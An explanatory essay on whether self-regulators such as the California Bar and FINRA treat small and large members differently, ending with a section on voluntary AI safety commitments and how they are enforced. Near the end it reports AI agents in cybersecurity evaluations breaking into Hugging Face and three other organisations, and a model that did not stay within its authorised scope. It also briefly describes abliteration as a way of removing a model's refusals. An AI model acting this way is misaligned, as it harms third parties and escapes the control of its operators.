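If biased staff cause a disparity, it should shrink when other people do the screening or when staff can no longer see the information that misled them. California tried a version of the second change when it stopped showing intake staff old complaints that the Bar had closed without discipline. The State Bar Court gives such complaints no weight as evidence, but staff could take them as a sign of a pattern. A lawyer whose clients complained readily would look more suspicious with each complaint, even if none had merit.

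The State Bar of California has archived more than half a million closed complaints, according to its *Ethnicity and Gender Discipline Analysis Included Annual Discipline Report*. Its policy covers closed complaints that are at least five years old. Davis Vanguard reports that staff now see fewer past complaints about lawyers of every racial group, but that they still see longer complaint histories for Black and Latino men than for white men.

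New complaints against these men also remained more likely to go forward, so old complaints were not the only cause of that gap. They may still have contributed, since staff can see complaints from the past five years, but a difference in the new complaints could also help explain why the gap remained. The comparison is by race, so it offers little evidence about solo practitioners, who might have gained more or less from the change. The pandemic and the notices about counsel also came at around the same time, so it is hard to tell whether the archive caused any improvement. The Bar could have avoided this last problem by hiding the old complaints in a random half of new cases for a year and comparing how many in each half went forward.

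## How does a self-regulator choose whom to pursue?

A self-regulator can bring more cases against small members even if nobody on its staff favors large ones, because it can't afford to pursue everyone. The State Bar of California budgeted nearly $75 million for its prosecutors and disciplinary court in 2021, according to the California State Auditor's *The State Bar of California's Attorney Discipline Process* (2022). *The California State Bar*, a hearing background paper by the California Assembly and Senate Committees on Judiciary, reports that the Bar opened 14,989 cases in the year to June 2022. The budget comes to about $5,000 a case, which doesn't pay for many days of work by a lawyer and an investigator.

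The Bar therefore drops most cases early. It closed 63% of complaints at intake, after 42 days on average, and another 33% during investigation, after 230 days. The remaining 4% or so reached the charging stage and took 449 days.

### Ranking cases on a fixed budget

Imagine an SRO whose staff have no favourites and want to prevent as much harm as they can with the money they have. They would rank their cases by what each unit of spending is likely to achieve:

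*priority = p × h / c*

Here p is the chance of winning, h is the harm that a win would stop or repair, and c is the cost of the case. Few regulators would write it down this way, but any regulator with more suspected violations than it can pursue has to make a similar comparison.

The case against Alder Securities is the unit for both harm and cost, so h = 1 and c = 1. The file is short and includes Ruth Alder's approval, so p = 0.9 and the case scores 0.9. A case against a large brokerage involves five times as much harm but costs eight times as much, and the staff have only an even chance of winning. It scores 0.5 × 5 / 8, or about 0.31.

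The staff should pursue Alder first. With a budget of 8, they could bring eight cases like hers and expect to address 7.2 units of harm, or bring the one large case and expect to address 2.5. They should pursue the large brokerage first only if the harm in its case exceeds 14.4 units. That threshold is high mainly because of cost, since the large case is eight times as expensive as Alder's, while hers is only 1.8 times as likely to succeed.

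This ranking serves customers well, but it produces bias. If the large brokerage had made the same unsuitable sale as Alder, its case would score 0.06 and would probably never reach the top of the ranking.

The SRO's choice also depends on the size of its budget. Suppose it has ten cases like Alder's and ten like the large brokerage's. It would need 90 units to bring them all. With 50 units it would bring all ten small cases and five large ones, and with 10 units it would bring only the small ones. Budget cuts should therefore reduce cases against large members first. That fits the sharp fall in FINRA's actions against large firms in 2025, when it was cutting back on enforcement, but the budget doesn't explain why actions against small firms rose.

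Large members do sometimes pass the threshold. A faulty fee calculation at a big brokerage can overcharge 50,000 customers, and a well-publicised case may also deter other firms, which adds to h. An unbiased staff would therefore bring few but big cases against large members, mainly for failures that affect many people, and would let their isolated bad sales go.

### What moves a case up or down the list

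Complaints, lawyers, performance targets and the number of possible culprits all change the ranking. The values below are invented to show which term each factor affects.

| Change | Alder's score | Large brokerage's score | Harm above which the large case goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.31 | 14.4 |
| A customer of the large brokerage brings documents (its p = 0.6, c = 6) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 9.0 |
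| Alder hires a good lawyer (her p = 0.6, c = 2) | 0.30 | 0.31 | 4.8 |
| Managers count only cases won (h no longer matters) | 0.90 | 0.06 | No amount |
| Staff can charge the large firm without naming a culprit (its p = 0.8, c = 5) | 0.90 | 0.80 | 5.6 |

A complainant's documents and testimony make a case cheaper and easier to win. The staff lose both if she withdraws, and a member with ready cash can pay her to do so. The California State Auditor found that the Bar had no clear policy for handling withdrawn complaints. Clients filed several complaints that a lawyer had kept their settlement money, then withdrew them, and the Bar closed the cases as a result. When the Bar finally looked at the lawyer's bank records, it found that nearly $41,000 was missing.

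A good lawyer lowers p and raises c. In the table, hiring one drops Alder's case just below the large brokerage's, although neither firm's conduct has changed. But the staff would probably turn next to another small firm without a lawyer, whose case still scores 0.9, rather than to the large brokerage. A lawyer can therefore protect one small member while doing little for small members as a group, unless most of them have one.

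Carol Langford, a law professor, argues in Davis Vanguard's *K-Fed's attorney got DUI in 2014, another attorney gets licensed* that the State Bar would rather go after one-person practices than lawyers who take a lot of resources to pursue.

If staff have a target for the number of cases won, h drops out of the ranking, and a case like Alder's beats the large brokerage's by more than fourteen to one, however many customers the large firm has harmed. A target for total fines would push staff towards large firms, since only they can pay large fines. Pressure to close files quickly favours members whose cases are slow to investigate, who are likely to be the larger ones, because the quickest way to deal with a complicated case is to drop it or send a private letter. The state auditor found that the California Bar put too much emphasis on speed.

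The last row of the table covers the difficulty of identifying one responsible person. At a large brokerage, a sale like Alder's might involve a broker, a branch manager, a compliance desk and the committee that chose the product. If the staff have a 90% chance of proving that the sale broke the rules, but only a 55% chance of proving whose fault it was, they have about a 50% chance of winning a case against an individual. FINRA can avoid this problem by charging the firm, but a state bar can't, so a large law firm gives its lawyers more protection than a large brokerage can offer.

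### The cost of antagonising a member

So far the staff have cared only about harm and expense. Officials may also care about their organisation's income and their own careers. Let L be the cost to them of antagonising a member, in the same units as c:

*priority = p × h / (c + L)*

For a firm like Alder Securities, L is close to zero. If L = 4 for the large brokerage, its case has to involve more than 21.6 units of harm to go first, up from 14.4. A case with h = 20 would score 1.25 on its merits and come first, but adding L reduces its score to 0.83, which puts it behind Alder's.

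L changes the order only when the large-member case's harm, h, is between 14.4 and 21.6. A case with h = 10 would rank below Alder's even without L, and one with h = 30 still ranks above it with L. Favouritism of this strength would therefore be hard to detect, because ordinary cost would already explain most of the cases the SRO didn't bring.

Part of L is money. Suppose a large member of a voluntary body pays dues that would fund 40 cases like Alder's, and has a one-in-ten chance of resigning if charged. The expected loss is 4 units. Even a public-spirited official might count this loss, since a member that leaves is no longer under the body's rules. This part of L should be highest in voluntary bodies and much lower at FINRA, where membership is compulsory. For a state bar, the loss of one lawyer's annual fee would be very small.

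Elections can help or hurt small members. If every FINRA member had one vote for every board seat, small firms would have eight times as many votes as the rest. That majority could defeat a policy that small firms dislike, but it wouldn't help one unpopular small firm that faces a charge. California lawyers elected some of the State Bar's trustees until a reform in 2017, and the State Bar now says these elections introduced politics into the process.

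The part of L that concerns future jobs falls on individual officials, such as one who hopes to join a large firm or to become a judge with a prominent lawyer's support. It can influence a case even when the organisation has nothing to lose.

### Why an SRO might go easy on everyone

DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005) concluded in *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* that an SRO serving only its members would investigate less often than customers want. Their reasoning depends on how customers pay for honesty they can't observe.

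In a simplified version, a broker makes an investment that will be worth $200 if it succeeds and $20 if it fails. Only the broker sees the result, so he can report a failure, give the client $20 and keep the other $180. If the SRO catches him, he only has to hand the $180 back. If the SRO investigates one in three reported failures, he gains $120 on average by lying, so the client has to promise a success fee of at least $120 to make honesty worth the broker's while. If it investigates two in three, a fee of $60 is enough.

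Brokers therefore earn more when their own organisation investigates less. Competition can't remove the extra income, because a broker paid less than $120 has a reason to lie. *The Enforcement Policy of a Self-Regulatory Organization* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2000), an earlier version of the work, describes lax enforcement as a way to reduce competition among members. It also finds that an SRO might carry out fewer investigations when they become cheaper. Because customers can leave, the SRO has to enforce its rules more strictly when they have better alternatives.

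Government oversight changes the result even if the government never opens an investigation. In the model, the government sees how often the SRO investigates, then decides whether to add its own investigations. These cost more than the SRO's because the government knows less about the trade, and clients pay for them. Van Koten and Ortmann turned the model into a laboratory game with three levels of investigation in *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (2014). The payoffs in their main version were as follows:

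| SRO investigates | SRO's payoff if the government never acts | Government's best reply | SRO's payoff after that reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 10 | Heavy investigation | 8 |
| 32% of the time | 17 | Light investigation | 10 |
| 67% of the time | 11 | None | 11 |

The SRO does best by investigating 32% of the time when left alone. When the government is watching, it does best at 67%, the level at which the government stays out. Van Koten and Ortmann report that their participants behaved as the theory predicts. The experiment is good evidence that people respond to these incentives, but the researchers set the payoffs, so it is no evidence that real SROs face them.

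All the members are alike in the model, so it gives no prediction about size. On its own, it makes the small firms' complaint puzzling, since lax enforcement would raise their profits too. One possible explanation is that the government judges an SRO by the number of cases it brings. The SRO could then satisfy the government with the least effort by bringing cases that are easy to win, most of which would be against small members. It could be lax overall and still look harsh to a firm like Alder Securities. This explanation extends the theory and doesn't appear in DeMarzo and his colleagues' abstracts.

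### Why large members might want strict enforcement

Large members may prefer strictness if it hurts their smaller competitors more. Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs. According to *Raising rivals fixed costs*, Steven Salop and David Scheffman published the first formal model of it in 1983, with one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones. Salop and Scheffman (1987) argue that it is a more credible threat than predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its rivals give up, and that it can be profitable even if the rivals stay in business.

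Suppose a new record-keeping rule costs small brokerages $5 a trade but a large one only $1, because the large firm spreads the price of the software over many more trades. If the small firms' higher costs push the market price up by $3, the large firm gains $2 a trade and a typical small firm loses $2. The large firm gains as long as the price it can charge rises by more than its own average cost. An unusually efficient small firm could still gain; if its costs rose by only $2, it would make an extra $1 a trade.

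Inspections can have the same effect as rules, because a visit takes up the owner's time at a firm like Alder Securities. So the theory predicts that large members will favour rules and procedures with high fixed costs, but only where small members compete for the same customers, since a bank gains little from burdening a small firm whose clients it doesn't want.

The theory does not predict that large members will escape punishment when they break the rules. It also applies only if they control what the SRO does. At FINRA, where staff handle nearly all settlements, large firms would probably find it easier to influence the rulebook than to choose the defendants. Their interests also differ from those in the model of DeMarzo and colleagues, where all members gain from lax enforcement. Large members should want strict enforcement when they worry more about small competitors than about being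 scrutinized themselves.

### Does law fall harder on people at the margins?

The sociologist Donald Black proposed a broader theory in *The Behavior of Law* (1976), in which the amount of law people face depends on their position in society. Greenberg, in *Donald Black's Sociology of Law* (1983), lists Black's five variables: the distribution of wealth, the division of labour, culture, organisation and other forms of social control. Black wrote about governments, so applying his theory to an SRO stretches it somewhat.

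The theory is useful here because it separates size from connections. Organisation means a capacity for collective action, and a firm of 500 lawyers has more of it than a lawyer who works alone. The *Reader's guide to Black's Behavior of Law* has a section on law that falls on the less organised party. Integration comes closer to describing whether a member is central or peripheral. *Law in Contemporary Society*, a course website at Columbia Law School, includes Black's proposition that "centripetal law varies inversely with radial distance". This means that when somebody at the edge of a community complains about somebody near its centre, less law is applied the further apart they are.

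In Black's theory the complainant's standing matters too, so the theory doesn't simply predict more cases against small members. Black also proposes that law increases with rank, so a dispute between two powerful parties should attract more of it than a dispute between two weak ones. If a retired customer of modest means complains about Alder Securities, the dispute is between two weak parties, and the theory would predict little response, whereas it would predict a vigorous one if the complaint came from a bank.

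Scholars disagree about whether the theory is sound. Greenberg found it logically incoherent and thought the evidence didn't consistently support it. A later article, *Still Paying the Price of Heterodoxy* (2002), replies that a wide range of data supports it and that sociologists have neglected it for other reasons. Even if Black's propositions hold, they don't explain how a person's standing affects a case. The Columbia website compares them to the gas laws before anyone knew about atoms. The terms p, c and L offer one possible explanation, because a complainant with little education may be a weaker witness and an accused person with powerful friends can do more damage if antagonised.

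### Did Tom Girardi's connections protect him?

Tom Girardi practised law in California for more than 50 years, mostly for injured people who were suing large companies. One of his cases, about polluted water in Hinkley, inspired the film *Erin Brockovich*. According to the legislature's committees, the Bar received 205 complaints about him, about 50 of them after it had taken action. None of the roughly 155 earlier complaints led to public discipline, and only 13 led to any private measure. The California Supreme Court disbarred him in June 2022.

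Girardi had money, fame and friends at the Bar, so it is difficult to tell which of these protected him. Nearly 60% of the complaints against him concerned clients' money. *Independent Investigation for the State Bar of California* (2023), by Halpern May Ybarra Gelberg, a law firm the Bar hired, describes the same pattern in many of these cases. Girardi settled a lawsuit and kept the client's share until the client complained to the Bar. He then paid, the client withdrew the complaint, and the Bar closed the case, even though the evidence of a violation was often clear.

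This method doesn't require friends at the Bar. Each payment removed a witness and made the harm look repaired, so staff who reviewed the complaints one at a time saw a series of settled disputes. Suppose 100 such complaints each have h = 1, c = 8 and p = 0.5. Each scores 0.06 and goes to the bottom of the pile. Combined into a single case with h = 100 and c = 20, they would score 2.5 and go to the top. The Bar's computer system made such patterns hard to spot because it sorted allegations into 672 types without grouping similar ones. The later policy of hiding old closed complaints from intake staff could also make a pattern like Girardi's harder to see.

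Looking for influence was expensive. In 2021 the Bar paid the lawyer Alyse Lazar about $25,000 to review 115 of Girardi's closed files. She found cases that staff had closed without a complete investigation, and particular problems with how they examined trust accounts that handled large sums and many transactions. She found no sign of improper influence in the files, but people who do favours for a friend seldom record them there. The Bar then spent about $1.2 million on Halpern May Ybarra Gelberg's investigation, which included 74 interviews and 23 subpoenas. The firm concluded that Girardi's connections had more likely than not affected how the Bar handled complaints against him.

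At least nine employees or board members had ties to Girardi or accepted gifts, travel or meals from him while they were at the Bar. The largest payments went to Thomas Layton, a Bar investigator. He, his wife and their business received more than $600,000 from Girardi's firm while he worked for the Bar. The investigators found no evidence that Layton decided any of Girardi's cases, but he seems to have helped Girardi in other ways. When a lawyer threatened to report Girardi, Girardi invited the lawyer to a meal, where Layton turned up and said that all complaints went through him.

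Layton also offered colleagues Girardi's help with their careers. A former trustee told the investigators that when he decided to run for president of the board, the outgoing president advised him to see Layton, who had not yet decided whether to support him. Girardi came to the table during the meeting but asked for nothing. Some people at the Bar believed that Girardi could have its executives removed. The investigators couldn't confirm this, but the rumour would have raised L even if it was false, because staff act on what they believe.

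It is harder to show that these connections changed the results. Staff with ties to Girardi handled at least nine of his cases, and people with a conflict of interest closed eight of those nine. All nine ended without public discipline, but so did all the others, about 120 by January 2021 on Halpern May Ybarra Gelberg's count. These figures alone show no effect from having a friend in charge of the case. Perhaps the connections worked mainly through fear and reputation, which would have affected every case, or perhaps most of the cases would have failed anyway.

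The state auditor's review suggests that other lawyers could also avoid discipline for a long time. One drew 165 complaints in seven years without any discipline and still had a licence. The Bar closed 87 complaints against another over 20 years, and sought disbarment only after a federal court had convicted the lawyer of money laundering. The auditor doesn't report that either lawyer had friends at the Bar, but this can't be ruled out, because in 11 of the 30 cases the auditor checked for this, the Bar hadn't documented whether it had considered conflicts of interest.

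The strongest evidence that connections mattered comes from a case the Bar's prosecutors wanted to bring against Girardi. In 2010 a federal appeals court sanctioned him for misconduct in a lawsuit over a foreign judgment. The Bar sent the matter to an outside lawyer, who recommended no further action, but several of the Bar's own attorneys wanted to reopen it. Joseph Dunn, the Bar's executive director, was a friend of Girardi's and flew on his private plane at least five times while in office. According to the legislature's committees, Dunn approved firing four senior attorneys within five days of the chief prosecutor's departure. Two of the four had been pressing for action against Girardi.

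Cost can't easily explain those dismissals, because the attorneys had already judged that the case was worth bringing. Dunn told investigators that he had only approved other people's decisions, but Halpern May Ybarra Gelberg thought it more likely than not that he was the driving force behind the dismissals.

The conduct of Robert Hawley, Dunn's deputy, is more ambiguous. When the Bar's prosecutors have a conflict of interest, an independent outside lawyer is supposed to take the case. Hawley secretly wrote the outside lawyer's report in one of Girardi's cases and recommended closing the case. He may have wanted to save time and money rather than do Girardi a favour. Hawley said that he had never met Girardi, and the investigators found no personal connection. A later inquiry, published by the State Bar of California in 2024, found that he had probably written 7 of 11 such reports between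 2010 and 2015, only one of which concerned Girardi. Outside lawyers are also expensive. In 2022 the Bar overspent its budget of about $456,000 for conflict cases by $431,000.

So Girardi's connections probably protected him more than his money alone could have, but he might have avoided discipline for many years without them. Neither protection depended on the size of his firm. A rich lawyer who practised alone could also have paid off clients and flown officials to Las Vegas. Even a lawyer with 500 colleagues would have had to rely on the cost of bringing a case if he had no friends at the Bar.

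### When should large members come first?

A scandal at a large member can damage everyone in the trade, which gives a self-regulator a reason to act before outsiders find out. Let R be the damage that officials expect if they let the member go, which is the chance of exposure multiplied by the harm to the organisation if it happens. R offsets L:

*priority = p × h / (c + L − R)*

(If R is greater than c and L together, the officials should pursue the member whatever else is on their list.)

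With L = 4, the large-member case with h = 20 ranks first again once R exceeds about 0.9, while the original case with h = 5 does so only when R exceeds 9.2. If officials put the chance of exposure at 5%, a scandal would have to matter as much to them as 18 of Alder's cases in the first example and 184 in the second. Fear of scandal should therefore lead an SRO to pursue the gravest violations at large members but leave their ordinary ones unpunished.

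The fear is weaker when the damage will come later and fall on somebody else. The Los Angeles Times exposed Girardi's ties to the Bar in 2021, after the Bar had spent decades closing complaints against him. By the time the Bar published its findings in 2023, everyone named in them had left. Their successors faced the legislature, where the chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee said he would leave the Bar's fee out of the annual licensing bill until the Bar had dealt with transparency and conflicts of interest.

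A large member's customers may also punish it by taking their business elsewhere. But *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007) finds that an SRO's investigations can crowd out this penalty and leave customers worse off. Customers who trust the SRO to deal with a bad firm have less reason to leave that firm.

Rivals push enforcement towards large members by making those cases cheaper and easier to win. If a competitor's evidence raises the chance of winning to 0.75 and halves the cost to 4, the large-member case with h = 5 scores 0.94 and ranks ahead of Alder's. An L of 4 would still outweigh this help, bringing the score back down to 0.47. Rivals should matter most where they can see the violation and lose money by it, as drug companies do when a competitor makes false claims in an advertisement. They are less likely to notice a theft from a client.

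Girardi's downfall began with a complainant that could afford to keep going. Edelson, a Chicago law firm, had worked with him to represent families of people killed in the 2018 Lion Air crash. In December 2020 it sued him, alleging that he had embezzled the families' settlement money. A federal judge froze his assets that month and referred the matter to prosecutors. Other lawyers who had worked with Girardi had complained to the Bar about unpaid fees, but they withdrew their complaints after he paid them.

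A government supervisor can help in a way that rivals can't because it has power over the SRO. In DeMarzo and colleagues' model, the threat of government investigation works only if the government would investigate more than the SRO does when left alone. A supervisor that finds complicated cases too expensive puts little pressure on the SRO to pursue large members. One that judges the SRO only by its number of cases may encourage it to bring more small ones.

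The supervisor also has to know which cases the SRO has dropped. Cases reach California's Supreme Court only after the Bar's prosecutors file charges, so the court never had the chance to rule on the complaints against Girardi that the Bar closed. The legislature controlled the Bar's fees at the time, but the Bar kept the complaints confidential and released the records only after the Los Angeles Times sued for them.

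## Which AI developers have been held to their safety commitments?

AI developers have no equivalent of FINRA or a state bar. They make voluntary commitments instead, mostly to governments. Of the five main sets of commitments, only the European one is backed by a law.

| Commitments | Companies that signed | Main duties | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | 16, from Apple and Microsoft to Cohere and Stability AI | Test models, share information about risks, protect unreleased models from theft, report publicly | None |
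| Seoul, 2024 | 16 at the summit, from Samsung and Google to Mistral and Inflection | Publish a safety framework with limits on acceptable risk | None |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | More than 20, from Google and Microsoft to small European firms | Document models, respect copyright, and manage the risks of the most capable models | None in the code, but fines under the EU's AI Act |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | None |
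| Paris call, November 2026 | Nine or ten, from Microsoft to Black Forest Labs | Disclose risks, support outside evaluation, build shutdown mechanisms | None stated |

### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House's first AI commitments in July 2023, eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, October 2025) is the fullest study of whether the companies kept these promises.

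The commitments became stricter for weaker developers between the July and September rounds. In July they covered only models more powerful than the industry's current frontier, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best. A company two years behind OpenAI could have kept releasing better models without triggering its promises under the July wording, but each new flagship model would trigger them under the September wording. Cohere and Stability AI, two of the smaller signatories, joined in September.

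At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Zhipu of China and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework defining an intolerable level of risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if the company couldn't keep the risk below that level. Because each company sets its own limits, two signatories could release equally dangerous models and only one would have broken its commitment.

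The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the duties in the EU's AI Act apply whether or not a company signs, and following the code is one way to show compliance with them. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The Act makes some allowance for small providers. It requires reporting commitments in such codes to reflect differences in size and capacity. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models, which few small companies can afford to train. But the maximum fine can be a much larger share of a small provider's turnover. As adopted in 2024, the Act lets the European Commission fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 million, the ceiling is 75%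 of turnover. A penalty of that size is unlikely because the Act also requires fines to be proportionate, but the maximum is still a greater threat to a small provider negotiating with the Commission than it is to Google.

Jahangir (2026) points out in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that there is debate over whether the Commission and national regulators have the resources to enforce the Act. If they don't, the ranking formula from the previous section suggests that they would drop expensive cases against large developers first.

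The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the narrowest range of signatories. Six of the best-known AI companies signed it on September 29, 2026, and no small developer did. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, counts it among the voluntary, industry-led safeguards that the current administration has favoured over binding rules.

### The Paris call

The most recent commitments came out of a meeting that French President Emmanuel Macron hosted on November 9, 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere signed, along with several much smaller companies, such as Black Forest Labs, a German start-up that makes image-generation models. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the meeting, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

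Official lists of the Paris call's signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries and ten companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It adds no companies and omits one, the Japanese start-up Sakana AI. The call remains open to new signatures, which may explain the extra countries but doesn't explain Sakana AI's absence.

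By signing, developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". This qualification could spare a start-up an audit it can't afford, but Microsoft could use it too.

Another promise is to build mechanisms for shutting down models, including during training and internal use. This suits a company that runs its models on its own computers, but a developer of open-weight models, which publishes their trained parameters, can't switch off the copies others have downloaded. The call therefore limits the duty to operations within the developer's control. It adds only that developers acknowledge the risk of people removing safeguards, for example by abliteration, which alters a model's parameters so that it stops refusing requests.

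The Canadian technology news site BetaKit observes that it is not clear how anyone will enforce these promises. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency's announcement set no timetable or system of sanctions. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the call lacks means of enforcement. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the areas where results are urgent, but the official Canadian text omits it.

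The call does have one possible link to law, because its signatories commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. This commitment is only as strong as each country's standards, so a company based where none exist gives up very little by making it.

### How 16 companies scored

Wang and colleagues checked what companies had done about their White House commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 items, using wording taken directly from the commitments. For each item, a company received one point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the item described, and none otherwise. They used only documents available by the end of 2024 and ignored leaks and press reports.

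Two team members separately scored all 480 combinations of company and item. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Vague wording caused many of the disagreements. For example, the companies had promised to protect children without saying from what or how.

The average score was 53.3% in the published paper's results, although its abstract gives 54% and the abstract on the journal's web page gives 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%.

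Wang and colleagues separated members of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, from the other companies, but did not sort the companies by size. The table below also divides the non-members into established companies and start-ups.

| Group | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Forum members | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67% | 74% |
| Established companies outside the Forum | IBM 53%, Adobe 50%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Palantir 37%, Apple 13% | 42% |
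| Start-ups outside the Forum | Cohere 43%, Inflection 37%, Scale AI 37%, Stability AI 37% | 38% |

(The paper prints 37% for Adobe, but its averages work out only if Adobe scored 50%.)

Outside the Forum, size made little difference. The gap between established companies and start-ups is about four percentage points, or roughly one item out of 30. Without Apple, which signed only five months before the researchers' cut-off date, the gap grows to about ten points, or three items. Both gaps are far smaller than the one between Forum members and other companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had the two highest scores, though they had far fewer employees than Apple or IBM at the time.

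The date of signing probably matters less than it appears to. Six of the seven companies in the July 2023 round belonged to the Forum by the end of 2024. The seventh, Inflection, scored below the average for the companies that signed two months later. Inflection is an unusual case because most of its staff left for Microsoft in March 2024, but its score doesn't support the idea that signing early made a company more diligent. Wang and colleagues suspect the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

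### Why did the start-ups score so low?

A low score can mean that a company broke its promises, that it kept them without publishing the evidence, or that the promises didn't suit its business. The scores alone don't show which explanation applies, but some of the details help.

The lack of public evidence must account for part of the problem. Only one of the eight commitments, public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything, so a company could score zero on any of the others despite good conduct. A start-up with 200 employees may test its models carefully and never report it, while Google has people whose job is to write such reports. Large companies also have more activities to point to. The researchers credited constructive steps even where a company's other conduct contradicted them, so Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations,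 even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

Publishing more didn't always earn a company points. Meta claimed to have met the commitment on sharing information by releasing material about its models to the public, but the researchers gave it no point because that material was already public. Salesforce claimed credit for a scheme that rewards people who report security flaws, but it earned no point because it hadn't specified that the scheme covered AI systems.

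Asking the companies directly might have filled some of the gaps. According to Wang and colleagues, a journalist at MIT Technology Review did so in 2024, asking the first seven signatories how they had carried out their commitments, and only Inflection didn't reply. Inflection had lost most of its staff, so it might have had nobody to answer or nothing to report.

Poorly fitting duties are a weaker explanation, because they raised some scores as well as lowering others. Some companies lost points because they mostly don't develop models, and so had little reason to describe how they protect a model's parameters from theft. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on this commitment, including all four start-ups outside the Forum. But eight companies automatically earned all four points for labelling AI-generated sound and images because they made no audio or image models.

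Scale AI, which mainly prepares training data for other developers, earned 11 of the 30 points. Four of these came from the labelling items, and it lost three points on protecting model parameters. Removing the labelling and parameter commitments, which fit Scale AI worst, would lower its score from 37% to 30%, because it would keep only 7 of the remaining 23 points.

Some points also depended on a company's connections. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because each had signed an agreement giving the US AI Safety Institute access to its models. A government institute with limited staff presumably seeks such agreements with leading developers first, so Cohere might have found it hard to get one. Seven companies got a point for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks, mostly because they were in the Frontier Model Forum, which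 also publishes technical guidance that helps companies carry out such commitments. These connections favour central members over peripheral ones, whatever their size, but a point or two can't explain a gap of 34 percentage points.

The public reporting commitment is the fairest test of conduct, because failing to publish is itself a breach. The start-ups did as well as anyone on two of its seven items. All 16 companies described what their models could do, and all except Apple described uses they considered inappropriate. Wang and colleagues released every individual score, so a researcher could compare large and small companies on the other five items. Until somebody does, thin documentation and distance from the frontier seem more likely than worse conduct to explain most of the start-ups' low scores.

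Other assessments cover fewer small companies. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit focused on the risks of advanced technology, asks experts to grade developers for its AI Safety Index. Of the eight developers in the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, Meta, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), DeepSeek and Alibaba a D or D-minus. The index left out Mistral, Cohere, Inflection, Scale AI and Stability AI. A small developer left out of the index would get neither a bad grade for ignoring its promises nor credit for keeping them.

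### Has anyone faced consequences?

The White House created no mechanism to monitor its 2023 commitments, and the Seoul commitments and the Paris call name no body that could find a company in breach. Apple, one of the richest companies in the world, scored 13% and Stability AI scored 37%, but Wang and colleagues mention no penalty for either, or for any other signatory. In this limited sense the companies were treated evenly, much as they were under Responsible Care, where the chemical industry's association expelled nobody.

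Developers can also change their own promises, whereas a brokerage can't rewrite FINRA's rules. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its main safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change may also conflict with Anthropic's Seoul commitment, depending on where the company sets its limits on intolerable risk, but nobody is responsible for deciding whether it does.

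The largest developers have attracted a lot of attention in 2026 for what their systems did during testing. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and later signed the Paris call alongside OpenAI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a brief independent investigation in August, which found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack.

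The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

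Some of these companies imposed consequences on themselves. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face and later shelved the planned release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. These pauses may have cost OpenAI far more than FINRA would fine a brokerage. But OpenAI decided how long they lasted, which a company under a real sanction can't do.

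Government agencies have more power. On September 30, 2026, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed an industry-wide investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers (Reuters, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*). Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

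The investigation is government enforcement rather than self-regulation, and it does not itself establish wrongdoing. It still matters for voluntary commitments because US law forbids companies to deceive consumers, and a public promise a company never meant to keep can count as deception. The FTC could in principle apply this rule to a start-up as well as to OpenAI.

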